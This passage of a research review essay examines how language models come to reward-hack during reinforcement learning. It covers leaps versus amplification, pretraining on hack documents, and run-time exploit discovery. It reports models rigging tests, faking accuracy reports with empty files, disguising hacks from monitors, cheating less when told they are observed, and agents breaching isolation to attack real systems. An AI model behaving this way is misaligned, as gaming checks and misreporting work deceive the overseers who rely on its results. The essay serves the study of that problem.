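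The best-known sudden shifts appear between separately trained networks of different sizes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for simulated tasks, including traffic control, COVID response and an Atari game, and used each to train networks of several sizes. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the real objective, and in four of those the change was abrupt.

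In one of the four, a network controlled a car joining a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down. Average speed went up, but so did average journey time, because the stopped car never got anywhere.

Pan and colleagues warn that trends in smaller models will not always predict what larger ones do. Rogero reports that more capable AI models have recently been hacking in more sophisticated ways, which fits the warning. But the sudden shifts Pan and colleagues found are between separately trained networks, so they don't show that any one network changed suddenly during training. The larger networks may have improved the exploit gradually, or the smaller ones may have lacked the ability to carry it out.

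### Predicting when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected the largest set of training records, with 325 runs on programming problems and more than 19 million rollouts. In most runs the model could define its own test function, much as in Wu and Tang's experiment. Deng and colleagues recorded the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacks.

A higher hacking rate before training did not always mean an earlier takeover. More rollouts per problem could make the takeover happen earlier, presumably because rare hacks then turned up sooner. Starting with easy problems also made it happen earlier, perhaps because the hard ones were left until late in the run, when few honest solutions competed with the hacks.

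They then built a simulator that treats each rollout as correct, a hack, or something else, with no partial exploits. At each step it samples some rollouts and updates the odds of each outcome according to the rewards, including the effect that a hack on one problem has on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model and used it to predict the typical takeover step in eight different set-ups with a 4-billion-weight model. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up.

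A model of pure amplification can therefore account for much of the timing of these takeovers, but it can't show whether the exploit first arose through a leap. The simulator gives every outcome at least a small probability at the start, so it can't represent an exploit that the model never produces. The simulator also learned its rules from runs with the same loophole.

For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI created about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits needed only a certain phrase in a comment. In a harder kind, the program had to alter the test inputs before the scorer used them to work out the expected answers. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution whose mistakes the tests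 had missed.

EleutherAI suspects that these Qwen3 models don't easily generalize hacking from one problem to another. It fine-tuned two larger models, one from the Qwen3 family and one from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Without being asked to hack, the Qwen3 model exploited fewer than 5% of the problems and the GPT-OSS model about 25%. When asked, both exploited about 35%. But Deng and colleagues' Qwen3 models often learned to hack. One likely reason is that the same loophole worked on every problem in each of their runs, whereas a trick that worked on one of EleutherAI's problems was little help on most of the others.

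### Telling a leap from amplification

A graph of the hacking rate can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict a long period with little hacking followed by a steep rise. It would help most to know how often the complete exploit occurs before training. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems, about a million in all. An exploit that never appears in a million samples probably has a rate below 3 in a million, averaged over the problems. If it then became dominant within a few thousand training rollouts, amplification alone would be an unlikely explanation.

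Records of the rare early cases would also help. Under the growth formula, 1/*p* falls at a steady rate while an exploit is rare, so the exploit might go from 1 rollout in 1,000 to 1 in 900 and then 1 in 800 over equal periods. A much faster rise would suggest that something other than the exploit's own reward was making it more likely, such as a newly learned skill. Researchers would need to count incomplete versions separately and record the reward each one earned.

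Researchers could test the cause more directly by saving a copy of the model shortly before the rise, then continuing to train it without rewarding the complete exploit and with everything else unchanged. If the exploit still became more common, honest practice or the reward for its parts must be causing the increase. If it stayed rare, the reward for the complete exploit probably caused the original rise.

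Beigi and colleagues did something similar, but after hacking had taken hold. At about step 180, when 40% of rollouts were hacks, they switched one copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests, and its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps. The exploit clearly depended on being rewarded by then, but making the same switch at step 100 would have shown more about how it arose.

### Do penalties create a barrier?

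If rewards for partial attempts help a model learn an exploit, penalties for them should hinder it. Suppose a model rewrites its tests in 30% of rollouts, and 1% of those rewrites weaken the tests enough that they all pass. The complete exploit then appears in 3 of every 1,000 rollouts. If a penalty reduces rewriting to 0.1% of rollouts, the complete exploit appears in 1 of every 100,000. The penalty makes successes rarer, but training will still reinforce any that occur if the reward exceeds the penalty.

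Wu and Tang tested several penalties. In one, another language model judged whether each rollout appeared to be exploiting the scorer. With this penalty, Phi's final hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 31.6%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 23.6%. Others used a score for how strongly the model's internal activity resembled its activity on sentences about taking shortcuts. They either subtracted an amount based on this score from the reward or multiplied the reward by a factor that fell as the score rose.

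The table shows what their formulas give for rewrites that score one standard deviation above the group's average. An honest failure with a below-average score keeps its reward of 0.5.

| Treatment of the reward | Failed rewrite | Successful rewrite | Phi's final hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.5 | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| Subtraction | −1.5 | 1.5 | 64.8% |
| Multiplication, strength 1 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 84.0% |
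| Multiplication, strength 2 | −0.23 | −1.6 | 24.9% |

Subtraction punished failed attempts most severely, but the stronger multiplication prevented much more hacking. Only the stronger multiplication gave a successful hack less reward than an honest failure. In this experiment, removing the reward for the finished exploit apparently mattered more than punishing the attempts that led to it. Even so, hacking remained at 24.9% in Phi and 15.1% in Llama.

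A penalty can backfire if it leaves an exploit's payoff in place and also catches honest work. Prime Intellect added a rule against using the letter "v" to a writing task that secretly rewarded the word "silver". Every use of "silver" now broke the rule, but hacking became more likely because the rule also excluded many ordinary words. The model soon ran out of honest ways to improve its score, and the secret bonus was the main thing left to learn. Wu and Tang's limit on correct programs had the same effect.

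Blocking some exploits can also redirect the model to others. Beigi and colleagues blocked two of their three exploits in a model that was already hacking. Within 60 steps, the remaining exploit appeared in 49% to 61% of rollouts, depending on which one was left open. The model's ability to explain that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it started using the exploit more.

Late penalties seem to suppress an exploit without erasing it, as Cotra had suspected. After 80 steps of reward based on the complete tests, Beigi and colleagues' model hacked in only 3% of rollouts. When they restored the flawed reward, the model was hacking in more than a quarter of rollouts again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They point out that the model could explain the exploits throughout. The remaining 3% may also account for most of the speed, because under the growth formula nearly all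 of the original wait comes before an exploit reaches that level.

Deng and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to disguise its hacks when the penalty relies on a monitor. A disguised exploit needs at least one more part than an open one, but each improvement in the disguise lowers the penalty.

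## Can knowledge from pretraining supply the missing steps?

RL can strengthen an exploit only after it has appeared in a rollout, and the model may first produce it because it read about it in pretraining. Pretraining data includes manuals for testing software, programmers' discussions of bugs, and accounts of people and machines cheating on tests. The model's weights may therefore hold every part of an exploit before any reward favours it. Abbe and Sandon had to design a special starting network so that SGD could learn parity, but pretraining gives every language model a similar advantage at the start of RL.

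### Half an exploit counts in pretraining

In pretraining, a model can learn an exploit one token at a time, even if RL would reward the exploit only when it is complete. Each token of text adds a term to the pretraining loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. Suppose a web page contains code for the rigged "equals". If training raises the probability of one token in that code from 1% to 50%, that token's term falls by log 50, or about 3.9. This happens even if the model still can't predict the rest of the code, and the code never has to pass a test.

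Pretraining knowledge helps RL more if the text described the whole exploit than if it described only the parts. A model that knows only the parts is like the one in the earlier example, where three independent steps at 1 in 100 each made the complete exploit a one-in-a-million event. If the model has read about the complete exploit, taking the first step makes the other two likely, because they followed it in the text. If each of those two has a probability of 90%, the complete exploit has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1 in 120. The base model then produces the exploit about 8,000 times as often, although the first step is as rare as before.

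### Teaching models about hacks before RL

Researchers have tested the effect of such knowledge by adding it deliberately. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens to a model after it learns to hack, so the model did not have to discover the hacks unaided. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks either by describing them in its instructions or by first training it on synthetic documents, which were invented articles, papers and blog posts that another AI model wrote to resemble ordinary text. The model then learned to hack during RL on Anthropic's own coding tasks and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety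 research.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models. They wrote roughly 70,000 documents describing the three hacks from Beigi and colleagues' experiment (the rigged "equals", the early exit and the settings file) and trained the models on them. This taught the models about the hacks but mostly did not make the models more likely to use them.

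In RL without any hints in the instructions, both Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion weights) then learned to hack in each of two runs, but neither GPT-OSS model (20 and 120 billion weights) did. When the instructions described the hacks but prohibited using them, all four models still learned to use them under most training settings.

A model can learn about a hack from documents and still not try it often enough for RL to reward it. With a hint in the instructions, the model is reminded of the hack on every task, but without one it has to recall the hack unprompted. The Olmo models were trained on the documents before they had learned to act as assistants, whereas the GPT-OSS models were trained on them after OpenAI had finished its own training. That earlier training may have made GPT-OSS less likely to try the hacks, but four models are too few to tell.

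### The same training without the documents

The clearest evidence that such knowledge can supply a missing step comes from Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four other open models on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described and condemned the same three hacks. They also removed text about the hacks from the examples that taught the models to follow instructions. After 500 steps of RL on hard programming problems, with no mention of hacking in the instructions, all four models hacked.

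The researchers also made versions of two of these models with RL but no documents, and versions with the documents but no RL. Neither kind passed the tests often, so the researchers had to give them extra attempts to collect enough passing programs. On these problems, the models needed both the documents and the reward to pass often. However, 500 steps without a hack don't prove that a longer run would never produce one.

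The models may have learned less from the documents than this suggests. Hu and colleagues at Meta asked one of the models multiple-choice questions about the hacks before it had seen any documents or had any RL in their experiment, and it could already identify all three as cheating. But the answer options explained how each hack worked, and it is far easier to recognise a trick from an explanation than to think of it while trying to solve a programming problem. The documents probably helped partly by making the models more likely to think of hacks they already partly knew about.

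The documents covered all three hacks, but the models did not come to use them equally. Gemma and Llama mostly used the early exit, and Gemma's program was usually just that one command. The larger Qwen model mostly wrote a settings file. None of the four models came to rely mainly on the rigged "equals".

Some exploits need no such teaching, since Wu and Tang's models rewrote their tests from the start. The researchers chose models from late 2024, before RL with automatic checks became standard, so that the hacking could not be left over from such training. It could still have come from pretraining, because ordinary code contains many test functions that print a message and check nothing.

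### Knowing how to cheat and being inclined to

Training on documents can change a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model with 70 billion weights on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose faults in training tasks. In RL, nearly every run with this model was hacking within 10 to 15 steps, faster and more reliably than runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny attribute this to both the factual knowledge and the approving tone. However, the instructions hinted at the hacks in both cases, so even the models trained without the documents had information about what to try. The tone therefore probably caused much of the difference.

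*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues), an earlier Anthropic experiment, focused on the tendency to hack. It used documents that discussed hacking without showing any examples of it. One set claimed that Anthropic's model Claude always hacks when it can, and the other that it never does. Training on the first set raised the largest model's hacking rate on a range of invented office tasks from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. Many of these "hacks" were mild, such as exaggerating a product's merits in a review.

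In a more serious test, a smaller model could overwrite the function that graded its code. The model could see the grading code, which included comments identifying the flaw.

| Documents | Attempts to overwrite the test | Successful overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | none |
| Claude never hacks | 0.01% | none |
| Claude always hacks | 0.09% | 0.03% |

Even at these tiny rates, a run as large as Sun and colleagues' would contain a successful overwrite about once every four steps. So a few sentences about what Claude is like, repeated across thousands of documents, could make an exploit common enough for RL to find, even if the documents don't explain how to carry it out.

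Later training can also undo this effect. When Hu and colleagues at Anthropic then trained the model to be helpful and harmless, using methods close to the company's usual ones, the rate of overwriting fell to zero or to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. They call the work preliminary and note that they made the claims artificially prominent by writing so many documents and placing them all at the end of pretraining. A few scattered web pages would presumably have much less effect.

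### Loopholes that someone has already closed

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, looked for exploits in laws and other rules instead of code. They collected 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, that had been changed to close loopholes people had found. They removed the changes and trained a model with 30 billion weights, asking it to plan how to score well under the old rules. The instructions didn't ask for loopholes. A second AI model simulated each plan and scored the outcome. Whenever a loophole worked, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training.

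Liu and colleagues define a loophole strategy as a plan that obeys the current rules while exploiting something they left unclear or did not intend. An AI judge counted a plan as a discovery if it used the weakness that one of the historical rule changes had closed. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. RL found at least one matching strategy for 61.25% of the changes (recall), and 90.85% of its strategies matched at least one change (precision).

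Most of this success did not depend on RL. The table compares RL with three methods that used the same number of attempts, 60 for each set of rules, without changing the model's weights. The synthetic rules contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the fictional rules contain the same loopholes, set in invented worlds.

| Method | Historical rules: recall (%) | Synthetic rules: recall (%) | Fictional rules: recall (%) |
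|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling 60 plans at once | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Prompting again after closing each loophole | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Recombining and varying the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| RL | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

On the historical rules, RL added 7.5 percentage points to what the original model achieved through sampling. Even this difference may not all come from the weight updates, because RL was already 10.6 points ahead on the first strategy each method found, when training had probably changed the model very little.

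The model could easily have read about the historical loopholes. The researchers found them in news reports, forums and policy documents, and they describe the strategies as well known. In one of its plans for the airline task, the model recommended "hidden city" ticketing, which means buying a ticket with a connection and leaving at the stopover because the longer trip costs less. It also recommended taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final destination. The plan matched nine of the ten later changes to the rules. A model is very unlikely to arrive at travellers' name for the trick by trial and error.

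Some of the model's discoveries in a task about drug patents went beyond the reforms that had taken effect by 2026 and corresponded to reforms that members of Congress had proposed but not passed. These discoveries are hardly new either, because the bills and the debate about them are public.

Any valid plan also earned some reward, and plans that scored higher than others in their group earned more. The study therefore shows that RL can bring out known loopholes when better plans earn better rewards, but it gives little evidence about loopholes that earn nothing until every part is in place.

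### How new is a new exploit?

The fictional rules were meant to prevent the model from relying on its memory of real institutions. An AI model rewrote each synthetic set of rules for a setting such as a magical academy or an alliance of planets, without changing the scoring or the loophole. Plain sampling still found 60.60% of the planted loopholes, so the model did not need to recognise a particular law. But the loopholes belonged to ten familiar types, such as improving a measured number without improving what it stands for, or staying just below a threshold. The model had probably read many examples of each, so it may have been recognising a known trick in a new setting, which is useful for reward hacking, rather than inventing a new one.

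Practice on known loopholes can help a model find others. A version trained only on the historical rules beat versions trained with RL directly on the synthetic or fictional rules by more than 15 points, though the researchers picked the best of several saved versions, which biases the result upward. About a third of the distinct strategies that RL found in the fictional worlds matched none of the planted loopholes, and Liu and colleagues count these as novel. They could instead be familiar tricks missing from the list, or plans that would not work. An AI judge rated the feasibility of RL's strategies in these worlds at only 1.9 out of 4 on average.

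EleutherAI found a similar pattern when it tested models on 13 kinds of coding exploit that their fine-tuning examples had left out. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were exceptions. For example, two of the models found a type that EleutherAI calls "mock functionality replacement" only after fine-tuning. The models' pretraining data might still have included the 13 types.

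Pretraining is therefore a strong reply to the original argument when somebody has written the exploit down, and a fairly strong one when the exploit is a known trick in a new setting. It is much weaker when the exploit combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, because the model again has to hit on each step independently. It is weaker still if the exploit depends on a fact that no text contains, such as a bug in a company's private scoring program. Knowing how such programs usually fail might help a model decide where to look, but it can't reveal the specific bug.

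### A clean test of a new exploit

A better experiment would use an exploit that the model could not have read about, a precaution similar to the one Sun and colleagues took when they invented a programming language. Researchers could write a new scoring program after the model's training data cutoff and build in a flaw that takes several steps to exploit. Before training, they would run every incomplete version of the exploit to check that none earned extra reward.

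Researchers would also need a model whose training text they could search. The Olmo 3 models are suitable because their developers have published the whole training process. Researchers would have to search for more than the exact code, since a description of the same idea in another programming language could help just as much. Starting from a version that has had no RL would rule out hacking habits from earlier training.

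As in any test for a leap, the researchers should sample the starting model many times before RL, but here they should do so both with the normal prompt and with a direct request to find a loophole. If the model finds the exploit only when asked, it already has the ability, and RL would only have to make it inclined to use the exploit unasked.

The central comparison would train one copy of the model on documents that describe the whole exploit, another on documents that describe each part separately, and a third on unrelated documents of the same length. All the documents should be neutral about cheating, so that the comparison doesn't mix knowledge with approval as Jose and Stastny's experiment did. Each copy would then go through the same RL several times. If knowledge of the parts is enough, the copy trained on the separate parts should learn the exploit much sooner than the copy trained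 on unrelated documents. If only the copy trained on the whole exploit learns it, pretraining mainly helps with exploits that people have already found. Giving each copy the same number of attempts without RL would show how much the weight updates add.

Finally, the researchers would have to decide whether the model can read the scoring program or its error messages. If it can, it might work out the flaw during the experiment, even if it had read little about such flaws beforehand. Running the experiment with and without that access would separate what the model remembers from what it can work out.

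## Can a model reason its way to an exploit at run time?

A model that can read the scoring program, or learn from its error messages, may find a flaw that nobody has written about. It can do this through planning and trial and error, without any change to its weights. Training then only has to produce a general problem-solver, which gradient descent can do gradually, because a model that reads code slightly more accurately or gives up slightly less easily solves a few more tasks honestly and earns more reward.

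Even if the original argument is right that no small change to the weights brings a particular exploit any closer, a capable model could still write that exploit out in full, just as it can write an honest program that nobody has written before.

Early in an online discussion of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it, one commenter argued that SGD need not specifically create the reasoning behind gradient hacking. The commenter compared this to how people think about Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that holds a small prize. A very reliable predictor has put a larger prize in the closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone. Some people take only the closed box because they want to be the kind of person who does so. Human evolution selected for general problem-solving rather than for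 this strategy, and people can apply that ability to a puzzle their ancestors never met.

The other person in the exchange agreed that a sufficiently intelligent model might work this way, but wanted to know how gradient hacking could arise in a less capable model, which would be easier to study. That is a fair objection, since the reply covers only exploits that the model can work out.

### What a model can learn from a failed attempt

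Suppose an exploit needs three settings, each with 100 possible values, and the scoring program gives a reward only if all three are right. There are a million combinations, so a model that tries them one after another needs about 500,000 tries on average. If the program also prints an error message that identifies the first wrong setting, the model can fix the settings one at a time, with about 50 tries for each and 150 in all. If the model can read the program's source code, it may need only one try.

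The reward is all-or-nothing in all three cases. A policy gradient computed only from the reward gets no information from the error messages, but a model that reads them can use them immediately.

During a long task, the model can also keep a half-finished exploit in its files and notes and return to it later, though this progress is lost between rollouts. Unlike gradient descent, the model can plan to make things worse temporarily, as a programmer does when breaking a working program to rebuild part of it.

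Run-time reasoning doesn't help with everything. A model that reasons well is no better at guessing a 128-bit key than one that reasons badly.

### Working backwards from the checker

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could run commands and read files. Thaman instructed them to complete the task and did not mention cheating or oversight.

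In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small classifier and submit it with a report of its accuracy. The model read the checking program and worked out that the program looked for three numbers in the report and a file containing the classifier, but never opened that file. It made up plausible numbers, saved an empty file and passed the check. In its reasoning, the model described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman detected the fake by recomputing the results on hidden data.

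The made-up report and the empty file would each have failed without the other, so this was a small all-or-nothing exploit. The model reached it by starting from what the checker would accept. It was also very easy. Many of the other exploits that Thaman recorded had only one part. In a task that took about eight commands to do honestly, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them with two commands.

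*BenchShield* (2026) describes exploits that linked several weaknesses. In the most common links, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) first gained control of something the scoring system trusted, which would presumably have earned nothing by itself. It then used that control to supply a false score or to exploit a scorer that accepts work when a check breaks down. The three most common kinds of link occurred 58 times. The exploits usually began after the agent had done some legitimate work, as one would expect if agents find them while working on the task. However, the systems' own records rarely showed whether an attempt had changed the score.

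### Two models with the same pretraining

Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that share their architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight into RL. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

The table shows these two models and three others. The harder tasks had the same exploits but took more work to solve honestly, with larger files, tighter limits and extra checks.

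| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploits, standard tasks (%) | Exploits, harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two DeepSeek models solved similar shares of the tasks, so general ability probably explains little of the gap. But all their training after pretraining differed, and R1-Zero had also learned to reason at length. The comparison can't show whether R1-Zero cheated more because it was better at finding exploits or because RL had made it more likely to use the ones it found.

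Thaman also reports a gap in each of the four task families, but those figures are hard to reconcile with the sample size. Each model had fewer than 100 scored results per family, so a single exploit would give a rate above 1%, yet V3's reported rates are between 0.4% and 0.8%. The overall comparison is safer to rely on.

All 13 models, with their weights unchanged, cheated more on the harder tasks, where successful honest solutions typically took 23 commands instead of 12. Cheating also rose sharply in sequences of five or more steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the model can't check for itself. Both patterns suggest that models turn to exploits in response to what happens during the task, although training could also have given them a habit of cheating when work gets hard.

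When Thaman could see a model's reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale. We would expect this if the models reasoned their way to the exploits, but a model can also produce a rationale for something it was going to do anyway. Hu and colleagues at Meta found that their coding models sometimes submitted a hack while their reasoning omitted it or presented it as legitimate.

### Several games before the first hack

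A better test hides an exploit that the model can't have seen before. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with simple text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave the model simulated files, which might include the answer to the game or buggy source code. Because the researchers had planted the exploits, a program could detect when the model used one without having to interpret its behaviour.

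In one experiment, three models each played 20 series of ten games of Wordle, in which the player guesses a secret word. Within a series, the models remembered all the earlier games. They often played several games, including wins and losses, before they first opened the file with the answer. After that, they almost always did so again. Two other models never hacked in this set-up.

The weights did not change between games, so the model could have reused the discovery only through its memory of earlier games. Pan and others (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, had found that feedback can lead a model to hack its reward without weight updates. The effect resembles reinforcement but can be much faster, because a model with the location of the answers in its memory can return to them directly.

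The result is too weak to support Roth and colleagues' description of hacking as "addictive". Some series may have made the model more likely to cheat from the start, and these would contribute both the first hacks and most of the repeats. The program also counts any reading of the answer file as a hack. A model might open the file the first time to see what it contains, though that explanation is less convincing for the later games.

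### A boat that goes back and forth

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models without training them on the task. It used adapted versions of small grid games that researchers designed in 2017 to study AI safety. Each game gives the player a visible reward and keeps a hidden score for what the designers actually want. The models played 100 episodes of each game.

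In Boat Race, the player earns reward by stepping onto arrow tiles around a circuit, and the designers want it to complete laps. In one episode, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells after step 36, repeatedly collecting the reward from the same arrow. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went around the track as intended.

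These results are weak evidence that models can reason their way to a difficult exploit. Moving between two cells earns reward immediately, so the model doesn't have to put several parts together to find it. It was also a poor exploit, since GPT-5-mini earned an average visible reward of 9.43, compared with 24.07 for the model that completed laps as intended.

The models may also not have known what the designers wanted, because the instructions left out the goal. Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without being told. They conclude that unclear instructions were not the main problem. But stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and they did not run this check on GPT-5-mini.

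A game called Absent Supervisor gives clearer evidence of a shortcut that models take without training. All four models tended to take a shorter path through a forbidden area, whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 28.09 but a hidden score of 13.39. This exploit is also easy to find, since the player only has to notice the shorter path.

### Larger exploits by newer models

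GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, found more elaborate exploits. METR (2026) tested it on software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

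A lack of partial reward need not stop a model, because it can use intermediate submissions, which don't have to score well, to collect information for a later one.

The cheating made the model's legitimate ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
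|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so the model apparently cheated in every usable attempt at them. METR also says the wording of the instructions and the tools around a model can affect how often it cheats.

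The largest known case came a month later. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their records were not quite complete.

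Risking a task to learn about the scorer lowers the expected reward in the short term, so a search that accepts only immediate improvements would not do it. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for the run-time reply than the benchmarks are, although it is a single case and the agents may have learned much of their approach in training.

### Seeing an exploit and leaving it alone

A model may find an exploit and not use it. At least one agent in the July incident refused to take part. On Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3 used one 11.8% of the time, though the two models solved almost the same share of tasks. The ability to solve hard tasks evidently doesn't determine how often a model cheats.

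But a low rate of cheating doesn't prove that a model saw the exploit and declined it. It may have missed the exploit or misunderstood the task. Çağatan and Zhao describe a game that tests whether a player will try to avoid being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on the hidden measure because it mistook the tile that switched it off for an object to collect and walked into it.

Some models also use exploits that they recognise as invalid. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents hacked in 57.1% of runs. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Instructions that stressed the need for valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding hacks reduced hacking in all five models they tested, but did not eliminate it.

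Some models may decline an exploit mainly when they think someone is measuring their behaviour. In a November forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) compared two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative. The extra line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, so the drop doesn't prove that the newer model would cheat whenever it thought it was unobserved. It does show that the same weights can produce very different cheating rates on the same exploit.

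### Why the rates differ so much

Tests published since October 2026 have found even wider differences between models. That month, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, a benchmark on which the estimated chance of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan later compared models on 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the results as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

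The rate for a single model also depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, and about 30% on the benchmark peralice was helping to develop. In Roth and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4-mini never opened a hidden answer file but exploited planted bugs in 40% of its series. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that METR's earlier examples of hacking came from particular tasks and tools and are not estimates of how common it is. The rates above also come from particular tests, so they are not estimates of how common cheating is in general.

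The differences between models show that not every sufficiently capable model will use whatever exploits it can find. But they do little to support the original argument. An exploit is still reachable if one widely used model can work it out and is willing to use it, even if other models are more honest.

### Where the inclination comes from

A model won't find many exploits unless it tends to look for them, and training has to produce that tendency too. Pretraining can contribute, but later training also affects how hard the model searches and what it does with the exploits it finds.

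But the tendency to look for exploits can develop gradually from habits that help with honest work, such as reading every file in the workspace, checking how the tests work and trying another method after a failure. Each habit earns a little more reward as it gets stronger. Training may also reward small cheats directly. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*, which summarises OpenAI's report on the July incident, says that earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour.

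So gradient descent may gradually strengthen a model's tendency to search for loopholes even if no gradual path leads to a particular loophole. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the searching comes from honest practice and how much from rewarded cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to trace such "motives" to their causes. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

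Until developers know how to remove the inclination, they can make exploits harder to reach. Thaman restricted the models' access to files, protected the scoring programs and added stricter checks. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. But these measures block exploits that researchers already know how to look for, and Thaman expects them to become less effective as models get better at finding subtler ones.

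## How does an exploit found by reasoning get into the weights?

When a task ends, a model loses what it worked out unless it saved its findings somewhere that lasts. But in RL, a successful rollout changes the weights, and the rollout includes the model's reasoning. Suppose a model reads the scoring program, notices a flaw, writes code that exploits it and gets a high score. The update makes both the reasoning and the code more likely, so later rollouts find the exploit more often, and each success reinforces the behavior. Cotra pointed out that even an exploratory attempt can start this loop.

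Training makes the model more likely to open the scoring program, more likely to look for a flaw once it has read the program, and more likely to write the exploit once it has described the flaw. If these steps start with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 50%, the exploit appears in 0.25% of rollouts. If training raises each probability to 90%, the exploit appears in 73% of rollouts, although the model still works it out from scratch each time.

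Whether the model also learns to skip the reasoning depends on the tasks and the reward. If every task has the same flaw, a rollout that goes straight to the exploit scores as well as one that reasons first, and a length penalty or token limit would favour the shorter rollout. If each task has a different flaw, a memorised exploit fails on most of them, and training mainly strengthens the model's search for flaws. Developers can stop a model that has memorised one exploit by fixing the flaw, but that won't stop a model that has learned to look for exploits.

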